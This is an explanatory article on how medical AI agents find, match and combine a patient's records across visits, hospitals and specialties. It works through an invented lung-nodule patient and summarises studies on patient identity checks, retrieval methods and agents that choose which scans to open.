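# How AI agents reason over a patient's records across visits and specialties

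## What an agent does with a patient's records over time

Medical AI agents are software systems that work through a patient's records in several steps to answer a clinical question. Each is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to read and write from very large amounts of text. The model requests a document or an image, reads it, and uses what it finds to choose the next request. Developers are building these agents for work that takes clinicians hours of reading, such as checking whether a spot on today's scan was already there two years ago, or whether one clinic has restarted a drug that another stopped. Most of the documents are easy to read individually, but there are many of them, they are stored in several places, and the people who wrote them did not always know of each other's decisions.

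### The longitudinal record and where it lies

A longitudinal record is everything clinicians and laboratories have recorded about one patient over time, including notes, laboratory values, medications, scans and reports. Much of its value lies in the order of events. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose family doctor noted forgetfulness ten years ago. Five years ago the patient's wife told a neurologist about episodes of getting lost, and two years ago a psychiatrist noted apathy. Any one of these notes might mean little, but in sequence they suggest a slow decline. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinicians have to put such sequences together under time pressure and often with pieces missing.

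Parts of a patient's record go missing partly because no single system holds all of it. A hospital's electronic health record contains the notes, laboratory values, medication list and usually the written reports on scans. The images are often stored separately, in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Scans from other hospitals are even harder to get. ASTP/ONC's *Request for Information* (2026) sought public comment on standards for exchanging images on behalf of the US health department's technology offices. It reports that outside clinicians may have no access to images, or may get only a low-resolution copy without the earlier studies, and that hospitals frequently refuse to send images electronically even though they can. Patients then carry the images on CDs between clinics, some of which have no CD drive.

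Software accesses the written part of the record mainly through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data. FHIR divides a record into small units called resources. Release 5, published by the standards organization HL7, defines 157 resource types. A Patient resource holds a name, a birth date and a medical record number, and a MedicationRequest resource holds a prescription. A program requests resources with a one-line query. In HL7's example, `MedicationRequest?patient=347` returns all the prescriptions for the patient whose number on that server is 347. The reply contains a list, a total and, if the list is long, a link to the next page. A program that reads only the first page can therefore miss prescriptions without receiving an error message.

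The query returns only what someone has entered as a prescription. If a doctor changes a treatment in the text of a letter and nobody enters the change, the query misses it. The number 347 identifies the patient only on that server. The medical record number is a separate entry inside the Patient resource, and a second hospital will normally give the same person a different one.

Standard ways to exchange medical images exist, but hospitals use them unevenly. Mandel, Gottlieb and Mandl (2026) write in *SMART Health IT Comments on ASTP Diagnostic Imaging Interoperability RFI* that the market still relies on physical media and on vendors' own viewing portals, which other software cannot reach through standard interfaces. They argue that the technical building blocks already exist, including DICOMweb, a method for requesting medical image files over the web. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* cut back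 US certification requirements for health software to make way for new ones built around FHIR. The data that certified US software must be able to exchange is a minimum set, not a longitudinal record, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green points out in *Diagnostic Imaging Interoperability RFI Shines a Spotlight*. An agent with access to one hospital's FHIR server can therefore read only part of the patient's history, and it may have no direct sign of how much is missing.

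### Why clinicians compare scans and meet across specialties

Radiologists call an earlier scan of the same patient, with its report, a prior. A single scan shows the body on one day, so radiologists need a prior to see the interval change, meaning what is new, worse, better, stable or gone. For a lung nodule, a small round spot in the lung, that change can decide what happens next. Growth between scans sharply raises the suspicion of cancer. *What Is the Magnitude of the Risk of Malignancy* (Long, 2026) examined this association in the records of a large US screening trial.

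Radiologists routinely compare a new scan with earlier ones. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, says that a report should include comparison with relevant examinations and reports "when appropriate and available". Often the radiologist can't make the comparison because the earlier scan is unavailable, for example when it is on a disc at the patient's home.

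Specialists also meet because each of them sees only part of the case. In cancer care, they discuss patients and decide on treatment at a regular meeting called a tumor board. No single specialist can master surgery, radiotherapy and drug treatment, which all keep changing (*Tumor boards and multidisciplinary cancer treatment*, 2026). Lung cancer meetings typically include respiratory physicians, oncologists, thoracic surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and specialist nurses (Gouliaev, Berg and colleagues, *Multidisciplinary team meetings for lung cancer in the Nordic countries*, 2026). The radiologist shows the tumor's size, its location and any involvement of neighboring structures, and the pathologist shows slides of the tissue and explains which features and markers bear on treatment (*Perspectives of Radiologists and Pathologists on Technology-Enhanced Thoracic Multidisciplinary Cancer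 Conferences*).

Neither list of usual members includes a cardiologist or a kidney specialist, yet a heart drug or failing kidneys can make a sensible cancer plan dangerous. Somebody has to bring those facts from the record to the team. Gouliaev and colleagues say that a good team decision depends partly on access to the relevant information.

### An invented patient

Every section that follows uses the same patient as its worked example. The patient is invented, but each of the complications is ordinary.

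| | Start | Middle | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodule on CT | 8 mm, January 2025 | 9 mm, July 2025, at another hospital, under a record number that differs by one digit | 10 mm, January 2026 |
| Kidney function (eGFR) | 61, January 2025 | | 27, January 2026 |
| Blood thinner | Cardiology starts it | Gastroenterology stops it after a bleed | Cardiology restarts it in a letter that never reaches the medication list |

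The eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate, is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood, based on a blood test. Healthy young adults usually have values of 90 or more. A fall from 61 to 27 within a year is a serious loss of kidney function.

The lung clinic now asks three questions.

To tell whether a patient's nodule has grown, an agent has to compare three scans from two hospitals. The July scan is the patient's, but the record number alone can't prove it because one digit is different. A difference like this could come from the other hospital's numbering or a typing error, but it could also mean that a scan belongs to another person.

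Radiologists inject contrast dye before some CT scans to make blood vessels and tissues stand out. The kidneys have to clear the dye, so staff first check the patient's eGFR, an estimate of kidney function. An eGFR of 61 would cause little concern, but at 27 the clinic has to weigh the benefit of the dye against the risk to the kidneys.

A biopsy removes a small piece of the nodule for the pathologist to examine. *Pulmonary Nodules*, a review for family doctors, includes biopsy among the options for solid nodules of 8 mm or more when the risk of cancer is high, alongside a PET/CT scan and surgical removal. A blood thinner makes bleeding during the procedure more likely, so the clinic must know whether the patient is taking one before deciding if the biopsy can go ahead. The patient is taking one, but the medication list still shows it as stopped.

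A hurried reader could open this record and find an eGFR of 61 and no active blood thinner, both of which were correct when recorded.

### What makes a system an agent

An agent here is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a record search or an image viewer and using what they return. Suppose the lung clinic asks about the biopsy. The agent requests the medication list and finds a blood thinner with a stop date. Because of that entry, it requests the later cardiology letters, which show that the drug was restarted. A model that answers from one pasted note doesn't look up records in this way, however good its answer.

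Researchers define agents slightly differently. Xu and colleagues count a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: intermediate results that influence later operations, calls to outside tools or databases as needed, memory of the task across steps, or several roles that divide the work. Putting a medical question to a general-purpose model does not qualify. Fan and colleagues use "agent" for a component that pursues a goal and "agentic AI" for the whole workflow around one or more agents. They note that the literature uses both terms inconsistently. Ardic (2026) treats memory as useful but not essential, and regards human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use rather than an ability of the agent. The disagreement matters little for the invented patient, because the task requires several steps, several tools and some way of keeping track of the task.

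A tool call is a single request from the agent to another program, together with the reply. In one call, the agent asks the FHIR server for the patient's kidney results and receives 61 and 27 with their dates. In another, it might use a program that outlines the nodule on a CT scan and returns its diameter. Fan and colleagues observe that the agent may pick an unsuitable tool or misread a correct output, or the tool itself may perform badly. Some tools also let agents write to the record, and Xu and colleagues describe agents that use FHIR to enter orders and care plans. With such access, an agent's mistake can become part of the record that the next clinician reads.

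The context window is the amount of text and images a model can take in at one time. A chest CT may have several hundred image slices, and a patient with a long illness may have thousands of pages of notes. If three full scans and all the letters do not fit, some of them must be left out. If the cardiology letter is left out, the model will answer the biopsy question as if the letter did not exist.

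The usual way around this limit is retrieval, in which a search program looks through the patient's record and gives the model only the passages that match the question. For the biopsy, a search for "blood thinner" might return the gastroenterology note about the bleed but miss a cardiology letter that mentions the drug only by its brand name. In much of the medical literature, "retrieval" means searching guidelines and research papers rather than the patient's own record. Fan and colleagues caution that neither kind of retrieval guarantees a correct answer, because the passages must also be relevant and recent, and the model must interpret them properly.

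Agent memory consists of facts or notes that an agent extracts, stores and reads again in a later step or session. After the bleed, for example, the agent might save the note "blood thinner stopped" and read it at the next visit instead of searching the record. Because this memory is the agent's own extract, stored separately from what clinicians wrote, the two can disagree. In this case, cardiology has since restarted the drug, but the note has not changed. A later section compares the kinds of memory that developers have designed to deal with this problem.

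### Six steps from the record to an answer

The agent has to complete six steps to answer the lung clinic. Their order matters because each step uses the output of earlier ones, usually without rechecking it. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual error" for output that looks appropriate given the record but is wrong because some context is missing or the model has misunderstood it. The invented patient could easily receive such an answer. The agent could report that there is no important growth, that contrast is safe and that the biopsy can go ahead, and it could support each statement with a genuine document.

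1. Confirm that every record belongs to the patient. If the agent accepts a stranger's scan because the numbers look alike, the later steps will calculate growth from two different people's lungs, and if it rejects the genuine July scan, they will have to do without it.

2. Find the relevant evidence. If the search stops at the medication list, the cardiology letter never reaches the steps that could have recognized the restart.

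3. Compare the scans. If the agent uses only the July scan as the prior, it finds a difference of 1 mm instead of 2 mm over the full year, and whoever decides on the biopsy may put so small a change down to measurement.

4. Carry the history forward from one visit to the next. If the agent saves "eGFR 61" without a date, it may read the value at a later visit as the current one, and the contrast decision then starts from kidneys that no longer work that well.

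5. Settle which recorded facts still hold. If the agent treats gastroenterology's decision to stop the blood thinner as the latest word, it passes on a patient who seems free of the drug, and the biopsy plan makes no allowance for bleeding.

6. Combine what the specialties have found. Any error that has survived this far enters the recommendation itself, and a board of several agents will not necessarily catch it if all of them have read the same outdated medication list.

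## Checking that every record belongs to the right patient

A scan can be genuine, correctly dated and correctly read, and still do harm if it is in the wrong patient's record. Misbinding means attaching correct information to the wrong patient, scan, date or image layer. Patient mix-ups happened long before agents existed. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) describe two cases in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. In one, surgeons removed a healthy kidney from a man who had the same name as the patient due for the operation. In the other, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record and followed its "do not resuscitate" order.

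### How hospitals match records to people

A master patient index lists everyone a hospital has registered, with their personal details and medical record numbers. Before adding new data to a record, staff or software look the person up in this index. With exact matching, they accept a record only if the chosen fields are identical. The method is predictable, but it fails when a patient has changed surname or a clerk has swapped the day and month of a birth date.

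Probabilistic matching tolerates such differences by weighing the fields. For each field, the software needs two probabilities: how often the field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and how often it agrees by chance when they don't. The first divided by the second is the factor by which agreement raises the odds of a match. Suppose the July scan of the invented patient carries the same name, birth date and sex as the lung clinic's record. With made-up but plausible probabilities, the factors are:

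| Field | Agrees if same person | Agrees if different people | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 95% | 1 in 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Birth date | 98% | 1 in 20,000 | 19,600 |
| Sex | 99% | 1 in 2 | 1.98 |

If the other hospital has a million registered patients, the odds that any one of its records is this patient's start at about one in a million. The three factors multiply to about 184 million, which raises the odds to about 184 to 1 in favor of a match. The software accepts a match above one threshold, rejects it below another, and passes anything in between to a person. Multiplying the factors assumes the fields are independent. Twins break that assumption because they share a birth date and usually a surname.

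Matching software may miss a patient's existing record, so that the hospital creates a duplicate, or it may add the patient's data to another person's record. Duplicates occur in about 5% to 10% of hospital electronic records, according to *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, and human error at registration causes up to 92% of them. An agent that searches under only one record number will miss whatever is in the duplicate.

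The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect for accredited US hospitals in January 2026, require staff to use at least two identifiers when treating a patient, such as a record number and a telephone number, but not a room number. In nursing homes, the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* let a caregiver who already knows a resident use the resident's face as one of the two. An agent usually has only the text and images it receives. If it takes both identifiers from the same document header, they offer little protection, because a header from the wrong patient will contain a name and a number that match each other.

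The two-identifier rule has not eliminated human errors. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports at least 67 wrong-patient errors in 1.7 million radiology examinations at one large academic institution, or about 1 in 25,000. The true number may be much higher, because the count includes only errors that were discovered. After a hospital began photographing patients while taking portable X-rays, staff noticed one error in the first 350 examinations and a second shortly before the 8,000th, though two cases are too few to establish a rate.

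### Where an agent can break the match

An agent can mix up patients if a developer gives it the results of forty patients in one request, because the model itself has to keep track of which value belongs to whom. Large batches also lower accuracy in general. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with 5 tasks at a time to 16.6% with 80, but they did not measure patient mix-ups separately.

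An agent that handles patients one after another can also mix them up if notes from one session remain in memory during the next. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) rates this as "possible", with moderate impact, in systems that isolate sessions poorly. The rating is based on judgment rather than measured frequency.

Scans from another hospital arrive with that hospital's patient number, and often someone has to attach them to the local record by hand. If that person chooses the wrong record, an agent that reads the scan later sees the local patient number and has nothing to indicate the mistake.

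Mixing up patients is more serious when writing to a chart, because a misplaced entry is false in one patient's record and missing from another's. Doctors make this mistake too. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned errors in identifying or selecting patients. One physician had clicked on a new patient's name but was still in the previous patient's record. Another report described a CT scan ordered for the wrong patient.

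### What happened when researchers tampered with the records

*Clinical Agents Don't Care*, an October 2025 preprint, tests whether agents notice when a patient's details do not fit together. The researchers used real emergency department records from MIMIC-IV, a public research database. They told each agent to extract diagnosis codes from visit headers with one tool and store them in the patient's record with another. An unsure agent could write "UNKNOWN" or abstain.

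Each batch contained ten records from one patient. The researchers left one batch unchanged as a baseline and altered one visit in each of three others. They replaced the visit's entire header with another patient's in the second batch, changed one digit of the record number in the third, and shifted the patient's age in the fourth. Six models made a total of 1.2 million tool calls.

The models missed most of the tampering. GPT-4.1 answered "UNKNOWN" to swapped headers in 17.4% of runs and never detected the changed digit or the shifted age. GPT-4.1-nano caught 4.4% of the swapped headers and less than 1% of the subtler changes. GPT-5-chat never identified a mismatch, although it left out responses in 12.6% of cases. A clinician could not tell whether a missing response reflected caution or unfinished work. The other models rarely abstained. A few lines of code comparing the record numbers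 in the ten headers would have found every changed digit.

The agents' instructions were to copy codes, though, and didn't mention verifying identity. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent checks identity without being asked, not how well it would check if asked. It also doesn't measure how often agents confuse patients in ordinary work, since the researchers planted every mismatch. Missing a header swap is more serious than missing a one-digit change. The swap leads the agent to copy another patient's diagnosis into the chart, whereas a visit with one changed digit is still the patient's own, so the copied code is correct and the agent has only missed a warning sign.

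Models do much better when their task is to look for errors. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 60 wrong-patient errors in the logs of agents working on simulated health records. In each, a data request or an order used another real patient's record number. Six open-weight models then judged the logs. Given the full log, including the record system's replies, they caught 98% of these errors on average. Half of the errors left the agent's final answer unchanged, so a judge that sees only the answer cannot detect them.

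The contrast with the copying experiment suggests that instructions matter a great deal, but the two tests differ in other ways. Ghafouri did not use near-identical numbers, and the log made clear which patient the task concerned. The judges, among them Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B, were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Newer agents still skip some checks. In *PatientAgentBench* (July 2026), a benchmark of agents that deal directly with patients, even frontier agents presented a tool's output without checking it against the patient's request.

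### Invented identities in AI scribe notes

An agent may also read notes that describe a person who does not exist. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and examined the resulting 565 notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for possible errors and set aside those it rated as unimportant. Claude Opus 5 and another developer's model, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each remaining error, and a third model settled their disagreements. A physician author later upheld 20 of 21 randomly chosen findings.

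Invented patient identity was the second-largest group of errors, with 93 findings from 34 consultations. Some findings describe the same mistake twice, so the researchers estimate about 49 distinct errors. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the scribe recorded him as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, the scribe filled in "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

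None of the scribes had access to a patient record. In a hospital, the record system would often fill in the name and sex, so these errors should be rarer there. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and dates, their main result, the share of notes with at least one verified error, fell from 31.3% to 24.8%. They did not test what a scribe does when the record and the recording disagree.

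A scribe's habit of filling gaps with specific details still matters for matching notes to patients. If a note records a man as a woman, a later check may reject it as another patient's. An invented name may also happen to match someone else's.

### Software, model or human checks

Before the model receives any documents, a fixed software check can compare the name, birth date and record number on each one with those of the patient the clinician selected. The software can also restrict the agent's tools. In the query `MedicationRequest?patient=347`, for example, it can fill in the patient number itself so that the model cannot retrieve patient 348's records. The tools in Scale AI's CliniCARE-Bench test environment similarly give an agent access to one patient's chart out of 364,627.

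Rule-based checks are fast, repeatable and inexpensive to run. In Ghafouri's test, a rule-based checker caught all 60 wrong-patient errors, but it had a rule for exactly that kind of error. It caught none of the 60 errors in which the agent used a wrong code for a test, drug or referral.

Rules on age and sex are weaker because they detect only contradictions. In a simulation for *Assessing Data Quality in Heterogeneous Health Care Integration*, researchers swapped patients' recorded sex and moved patients into a different age group, such as from child to adult, which broke rules about which diagnoses fit which patients. A smaller change in age could easily go undetected. Comparing birth dates is safer than comparing ages, because the same patient's age can differ between visits.

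A fixed check can't detect that a document with the right number has the wrong contents. One of the Swiss physicians reported a surgical consent form uploaded as a PDF to another patient's file. A model that reads the form might detect that the operation makes no sense for the patient whose file it is in.

The drawback of using a model to check records is false alarms. In Ghafouri's test, judges given the full log flagged 6% of correct runs on average. If 1% of runs contained an error of any kind, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real. Wrong-patient errors may be far rarer. At the radiology department's known rate of 1 in 25,000, a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would raise about 750 false warnings for each real error, and staff would soon stop reading them.

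Developers can combine the two kinds of check. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in October 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, on simulated radiology paperwork. Every configuration included a fixed check for patient consistency, so the results don't show how often the agents would mix up patients without one. Some configurations added further rules, including one that required each cited source to belong to the same patient and examination. That rule stopped an agent that was about to record a finding from the previous day's chest X-ray in the summary of a CT scan.

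The extra rules added two seconds to Claude Sonnet 5.5's average of 25 seconds per task, but 64% of the actions the rules blocked would have been correct. With a model checker as well, that share was 68%. The agents could revise a blocked action, so Eminovic and colleagues saw no measurable loss of completed work. In a clinic, each unnecessary block would require another attempt or a person's time.

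People can check a record in ways that software and models can't, such as asking the patient or telephoning the other hospital. Photographs help them identify patients. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that when records in a children's hospital system showed the patient's picture, doctors had 40% lower odds of withdrawing an order and placing it again, which is a sign of ordering for the wrong patient. In *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions*, technologists who had filed an X-ray under the wrong name used a photograph taken with it to work out whose it was. Human checking is slow, and Weatherford and colleagues note that staff sometimes skip it, so it makes sense to save it for the records that a fixed check can't settle.

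### One wrong digit on the July scan

The name, birth date and sex on the July scan gave odds of about 184 to 1 that it belongs to the patient. One digit of its number differs, and how that affects the odds depends on who issued the number.

If the two hospitals number their patients independently, the differing digit is not evidence for or against a match, because the same patient would normally have different numbers at the two hospitals. Similar or even identical numbers would be a coincidence, so the software has to compare each number together with the name of the hospital that issued it.

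If the hospitals share a numbering system, the mismatched digit counts against the match. If staff enter the number correctly 99% of the time, two records of the same person will have different numbers in about 1% of cases, while records of different people almost always will. The odds that the records belong to the same person therefore fall a hundredfold, from 184 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, which is too low for the clinic to rely on.

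A check digit, which is calculated from the rest of the number, would help here. Weatherford and colleagues list it among the practices that the current US safety guide recommends. In common schemes, changing any single digit makes the number invalid, so two valid numbers never differ in just one digit. If the clinic's number is valid, the one on the July scan must therefore contain an error. That makes a typing mistake likely but does not prove whose number the clerk meant to type, because an invalid eight-digit number can be one digit away from eight valid ones.

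If the agent rejects the July scan, it can still see the full year's growth, from 8 mm in January 2025 to 10 mm in January 2026. It loses the 9 mm measurement in between, which shows that the nodule grew at a steady pace. It may also lose the other hospital's letters and prescriptions filed under the same number. The loss would be greater if the July scan were the only earlier scan available for comparison.

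Accepting a stranger's scan could lead the clinic to act too late or too soon. If the stranger's nodule measured 10 mm in July, the patient's 10 mm nodule would seem not to have grown for six months, and the clinic might wait. If the stranger's measured 5 mm, the patient's would seem to have doubled in diameter and grown to eight times the volume, and the clinic might rush to biopsy a patient who is taking a blood thinner. Every measurement would be correct, and if the agent saved the comparison to the chart, the next reader would find no sign of the mix-up.

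A wrongly rejected scan is easier to correct than a wrongly accepted one if the agent keeps it visible. The agent should therefore list the July scan as unconfirmed, report the growth between the two January scans, and ask a member of staff to call the other hospital. The hospital confirms that a clerk mistyped the number, and the 9 mm measurement goes back into the series.

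## Finding the relevant evidence in years of records

Once the other hospital has confirmed the July scan, the patient's documents have all been identified. The agent then has to find the few that matter for the lung clinic's questions. Developers have four main ways to get evidence from a long record to the model. They can give the model the whole record, run one search, repeat the search until the results seem sufficient, or let the model plan its own search with tools.

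In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) compared all four on the records of people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for many years with one drug combination after another. The examples below are their versions of the four.

### Four ways to get evidence to the model

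Giving the model the whole record requires no search. A program joins the patient's documents and laboratory values into one text, newest first, until the context window is full. The model can then use a letter that nobody thought to look for. But if the record doesn't fit, the program leaves out the oldest documents. Moll and colleagues also cite evidence that models make too little use of the middle of a long input.

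The amount of computing this method needs depends on the length of the record, which developers measure in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. About a tenth of the myeloma records were longer than 245,000 tokens, according to an earlier version of the study, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026). Answering ten separate questions about a record of that length would mean reading about 2.5 million tokens, unless the system can reuse its earlier reading. The file format also affects the length. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) found that an average patient's complete record came to about 3 million tokens in the nested format that FHIR servers return, far too much for the models they tested.

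For a single retrieval pass, software cuts the record into passages, which were roughly 50 to 350 words long in the myeloma study. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The language model reads only those passages and answers. This is quick and inexpensive, and it suits questions that a single document can answer. If the right passage is not among the results, the model cannot search again.

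Repeated retrieval can find evidence that the first search missed. The language model rewrites the question as several narrower searches, and the software runs each one both by keyword and by meaning. Another model sorts the combined results by relevance. The language model then checks whether they are enough to answer the question and, if not, starts another round. Each round adds time and cost, and every question goes through the same cycle, whether it concerns a laboratory value or ten years of treatment.

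An agent can adapt the search to the question. The myeloma agent first works out what information it needs and chooses instructions from a library of 42 "skills", in combinations that vary with the hematologist's question. It then writes a plan that gives each step a tool, a search term and a stopping condition. For up to eight rounds, it calls a tool, notes what it has found and what is still missing, and decides what to do next. It can limit a search to one type of report or a range of dates, request laboratory values directly, or use a calculator that stages the cancer by fixed rules. Finally, it writes an answer with citations. The process takes at least four calls to the language model, and often many more.

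### The myeloma comparison

Moll and colleagues used the records of 811 patients treated at the university hospital of the Technical University of Munich between 2001 and 2026. The records contain 44,962 documents and more than 1.3 million laboratory values. For the main test, the researchers sampled 100 patients and asked five questions about each. Two oncologists answered every question independently, and a senior hematologist settled their disagreements. The researchers excluded questions that could not be answered from the records, which left 469.

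Of these, 200 were simple lookups, such as whether the patient was currently taking a particular drug. Another 179 required the system to combine several dates or documents, such as listing every period of treatment with one drug. The remaining 90 required it to apply a rule with several criteria, such as the conditions for receiving CAR-T cell therapy, a treatment with modified immune cells.

All the systems in the main comparison used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025 that the hospital could run on its own computers. The scores below show concordance, the share of answers that matched the one the experts agreed on, with partial credit for incomplete lists.

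| System | All 469 questions | 90 rule-based questions | Ten longest records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 75.8% | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Repeated retrieval | 75.7% | 56.8% | 65.1% |
| Repeated retrieval with skill library | 79.0% | 61.4% | 66.6% |
| Agent with skill library | 80.1% | 66.9% | 76.9% |

A single retrieval pass scored 71.5% overall. Repeated retrieval scored about four points higher, and giving the model the whole record did no better than repeated retrieval.

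The agent scored 4.4 points higher than plain repeated retrieval, and most of that gain came from the skill library. When the researchers gave repeated retrieval the same library, its score rose by 3.3 points. The remaining 1.1 points could easily be chance. Without the library, the agent's score fell to 76.6%, less than a point above plain repeated retrieval.

The skills are written instructions, some of which explain how to reconstruct a course of treatment or judge whether a patient qualifies for a therapy. Others list abbreviations, match brand names to generic drug names, or specify which document takes precedence when two conflict. A hospital can therefore get much of the benefit without building an agent, by writing down how its specialists read a record. These instructions are specific to myeloma, so a lung clinic would have to write its own.

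### Where the agent design made a difference

The agent's advantage was clearest on the ten longest records. Adding the skill library to repeated retrieval raised its score by only 1.5 points on these records, and the agent scored 10.3 points above that combination (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 17.5). On the shortest records, the agent scored 1.6 points lower than repeated retrieval with the library, a difference that could be due to chance.

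Moll and colleagues removed the agent's search filters, written plan, running notes and calculators one at a time, and the overall score changed by at most 0.4 points. No single part therefore explains the agent's result on long records. The researchers suggest that the parts matter together, once there is more material than a model can reliably combine in one answer.

The ten patients account for only 47 questions, so a difference of 10.3 points corresponds to about five answers. The comparison with whole-record input also depends on the model, because gpt-oss-120b can take in only about 130,000 tokens, which left out roughly half or more of each patient's record. A newer model with a window of a million tokens could read a record of 245,000 tokens in full, although it might still overlook something.

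The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of search method. The researchers repeated the comparison with five models that a hospital can run itself, and the agent had the highest score with three of them. With Gemma 4 31B, repeated retrieval scored 82.4% and the agent 81.6%, both higher than the agent's 80.1% with gpt-oss-120b. The agent helped least with the two models that already did best without it, so its advantage may shrink as models improve. The researchers could not test the leading commercial models because the hospital's privacy rules did not allow sending them the records.

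The researchers also ran the systems on 20 myeloma patients from MIMIC-IV, the American research database. The agent scored 84.9%, and repeated retrieval with the skill library scored 84.2%. The library helped at a second hospital and in another language, but with only 89 questions, the uncertainty ranges of all the systems overlapped.

These results give little reason to add an agent's extra steps for a short record or a simple lookup. Repeated retrieval with good instructions did just as well on lookups, scoring 88.0% against the agent's 86.5%. Reading the whole record is also reasonable if it fits comfortably in the context window, especially when nobody can predict the wording of the relevant document. An agent makes most sense for long records and for questions with several criteria, though its 5.4-point lead over repeated retrieval with the library on those questions was not statistically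 significant.

### Similar error rates, more serious errors

The agent gave a wrong answer to 57 of the 469 questions (12.2%). The oncologists had disagreed with each other about as often, on 64 questions (13.6%), not counting differences in wording, detail or interpretation. By this measure, the agent seems about as reliable as a specialist.

The senior hematologist judged 33 of the agent's errors (7.0% of all questions) to be clinically significant, compared with 12 of the oncologists' disagreements (2.6%). An error was clinically significant if a doctor relying on the answer would be expected to manage the patient differently.

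The comparison could be unfair to either the agent or the oncologists. The researchers classified the agent's errors from a run in which it scored 77.8%, below its average. Each disagreement involves two oncologists, and normally only one of them is wrong, so an individual oncologist's rate of serious error may be lower than 2.6%. However, the count misses mistakes that both oncologists made. The senior hematologist who judged the errors had also drafted the questions, but a second rater who had not seen those judgments largely agreed with them on a sample of 46 cases.

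The agent made a clinically significant error on 7.0% of lookups, 6.7% of questions about timing and 7.8% of rule-based questions, so easy questions were about as risky as hard ones. The lung clinic's question about the blood thinner is the same kind of lookup, and a clinician might be tempted to accept the answer without checking it.

Checking the citations would catch only some of the mistakes. Two reviewers examined 96 of the agent's answers, half of which differed from the experts' answer. The cited documents fully supported 26 of the 48 that differed. Some of those 26 were defensible readings of an ambiguous record, but others were wrong. When the citations gave no support at all, the reason in 83% of cases was that the search had missed a relevant document. In the rest, the agent had retrieved the document but not used it.

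### Choosing which scans to open

The myeloma agent searched text. An agent working with scans also has to choose which visits, organs and image types to open. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this choice and a small model trained to make it, both called CASE.

The test uses MRI scans of 4,739 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each participant had two imaging visits, typically a little over two years apart, with scans of some combination of the whole body, heart, brain, liver and pancreas. The agent receives a short description of the participant and a multiple-choice question about a diagnosis. It can list the available images, open a view, compare the two visits, measure an organ or read a draft report by another AI model. The next section covers how well models read the images they open.

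In one example, the agent must decide which liver conditions the evidence supports. It compares fat-sensitive scans from both visits, opens a more detailed view, and measures the liver, which has grown from 1,151 to 1,263 ml. A draft report mentions a spot that needs "further characterization". Because the spot has not changed between the visits, the agent concludes that the patient has a fatty liver and a benign lesion, which matches the reference answer.

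Shao and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They first trained it to imitate about 140,000 recorded searches by a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Max. They then had it run its own searches and rewarded it for correct answers and well-argued conclusions. They tested the same trained model in three roles, with different instructions and tools. One role mainly measures organs, one views images, and one can use every source.

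On 4,850 questions about 455 participants who were not in the training data, CASE averaged 76.1% across the three roles. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 68.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 65.3% with the same tools and limits. The untrained Qwen3-VL-8B scored 46.0%. Both commercial models are older than the strongest systems of December 2026.

CASE was trained on thousands of questions of the same form from the same study, while the commercial models had only the instructions. The result shows how much training on a particular search task can help a small model. It doesn't show that CASE is the better clinical agent in general. Even within the test, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 76.3% to CASE's 69.6% on the largest group of questions, which ask for a single recorded diagnosis.

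The researchers also varied the evidence that CASE could use. It answered 38.6% of questions correctly when given only the question and answer options, and 52.7% when also given the participant's description. Adding a fixed selection of evidence, chosen by a rule, raised this to 66.0%. When CASE searched for evidence itself, making about five tool calls per question, it reached 76.1%. Without the follow-up visit it scored 64.6%, so the second scan contributed to its accuracy.

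Part of the ten-point gain over the fixed selection probably reflects what CASE was trained to do. The version trained only to imitate the larger model gained 3.5 points by doing its own searches. Letting a model choose its evidence may therefore help little until it has learned to choose well.

The test's main weakness is its answer key, which comes from diagnosis codes and doctors' diagnoses. Nobody established that the scans show these conditions. Questions about allergies, high blood pressure or family history may have no visible answer on an MRI. An agent will lose the point if it correctly sees a condition that nobody coded, and it may gain points by guessing from the patient's age and sex.

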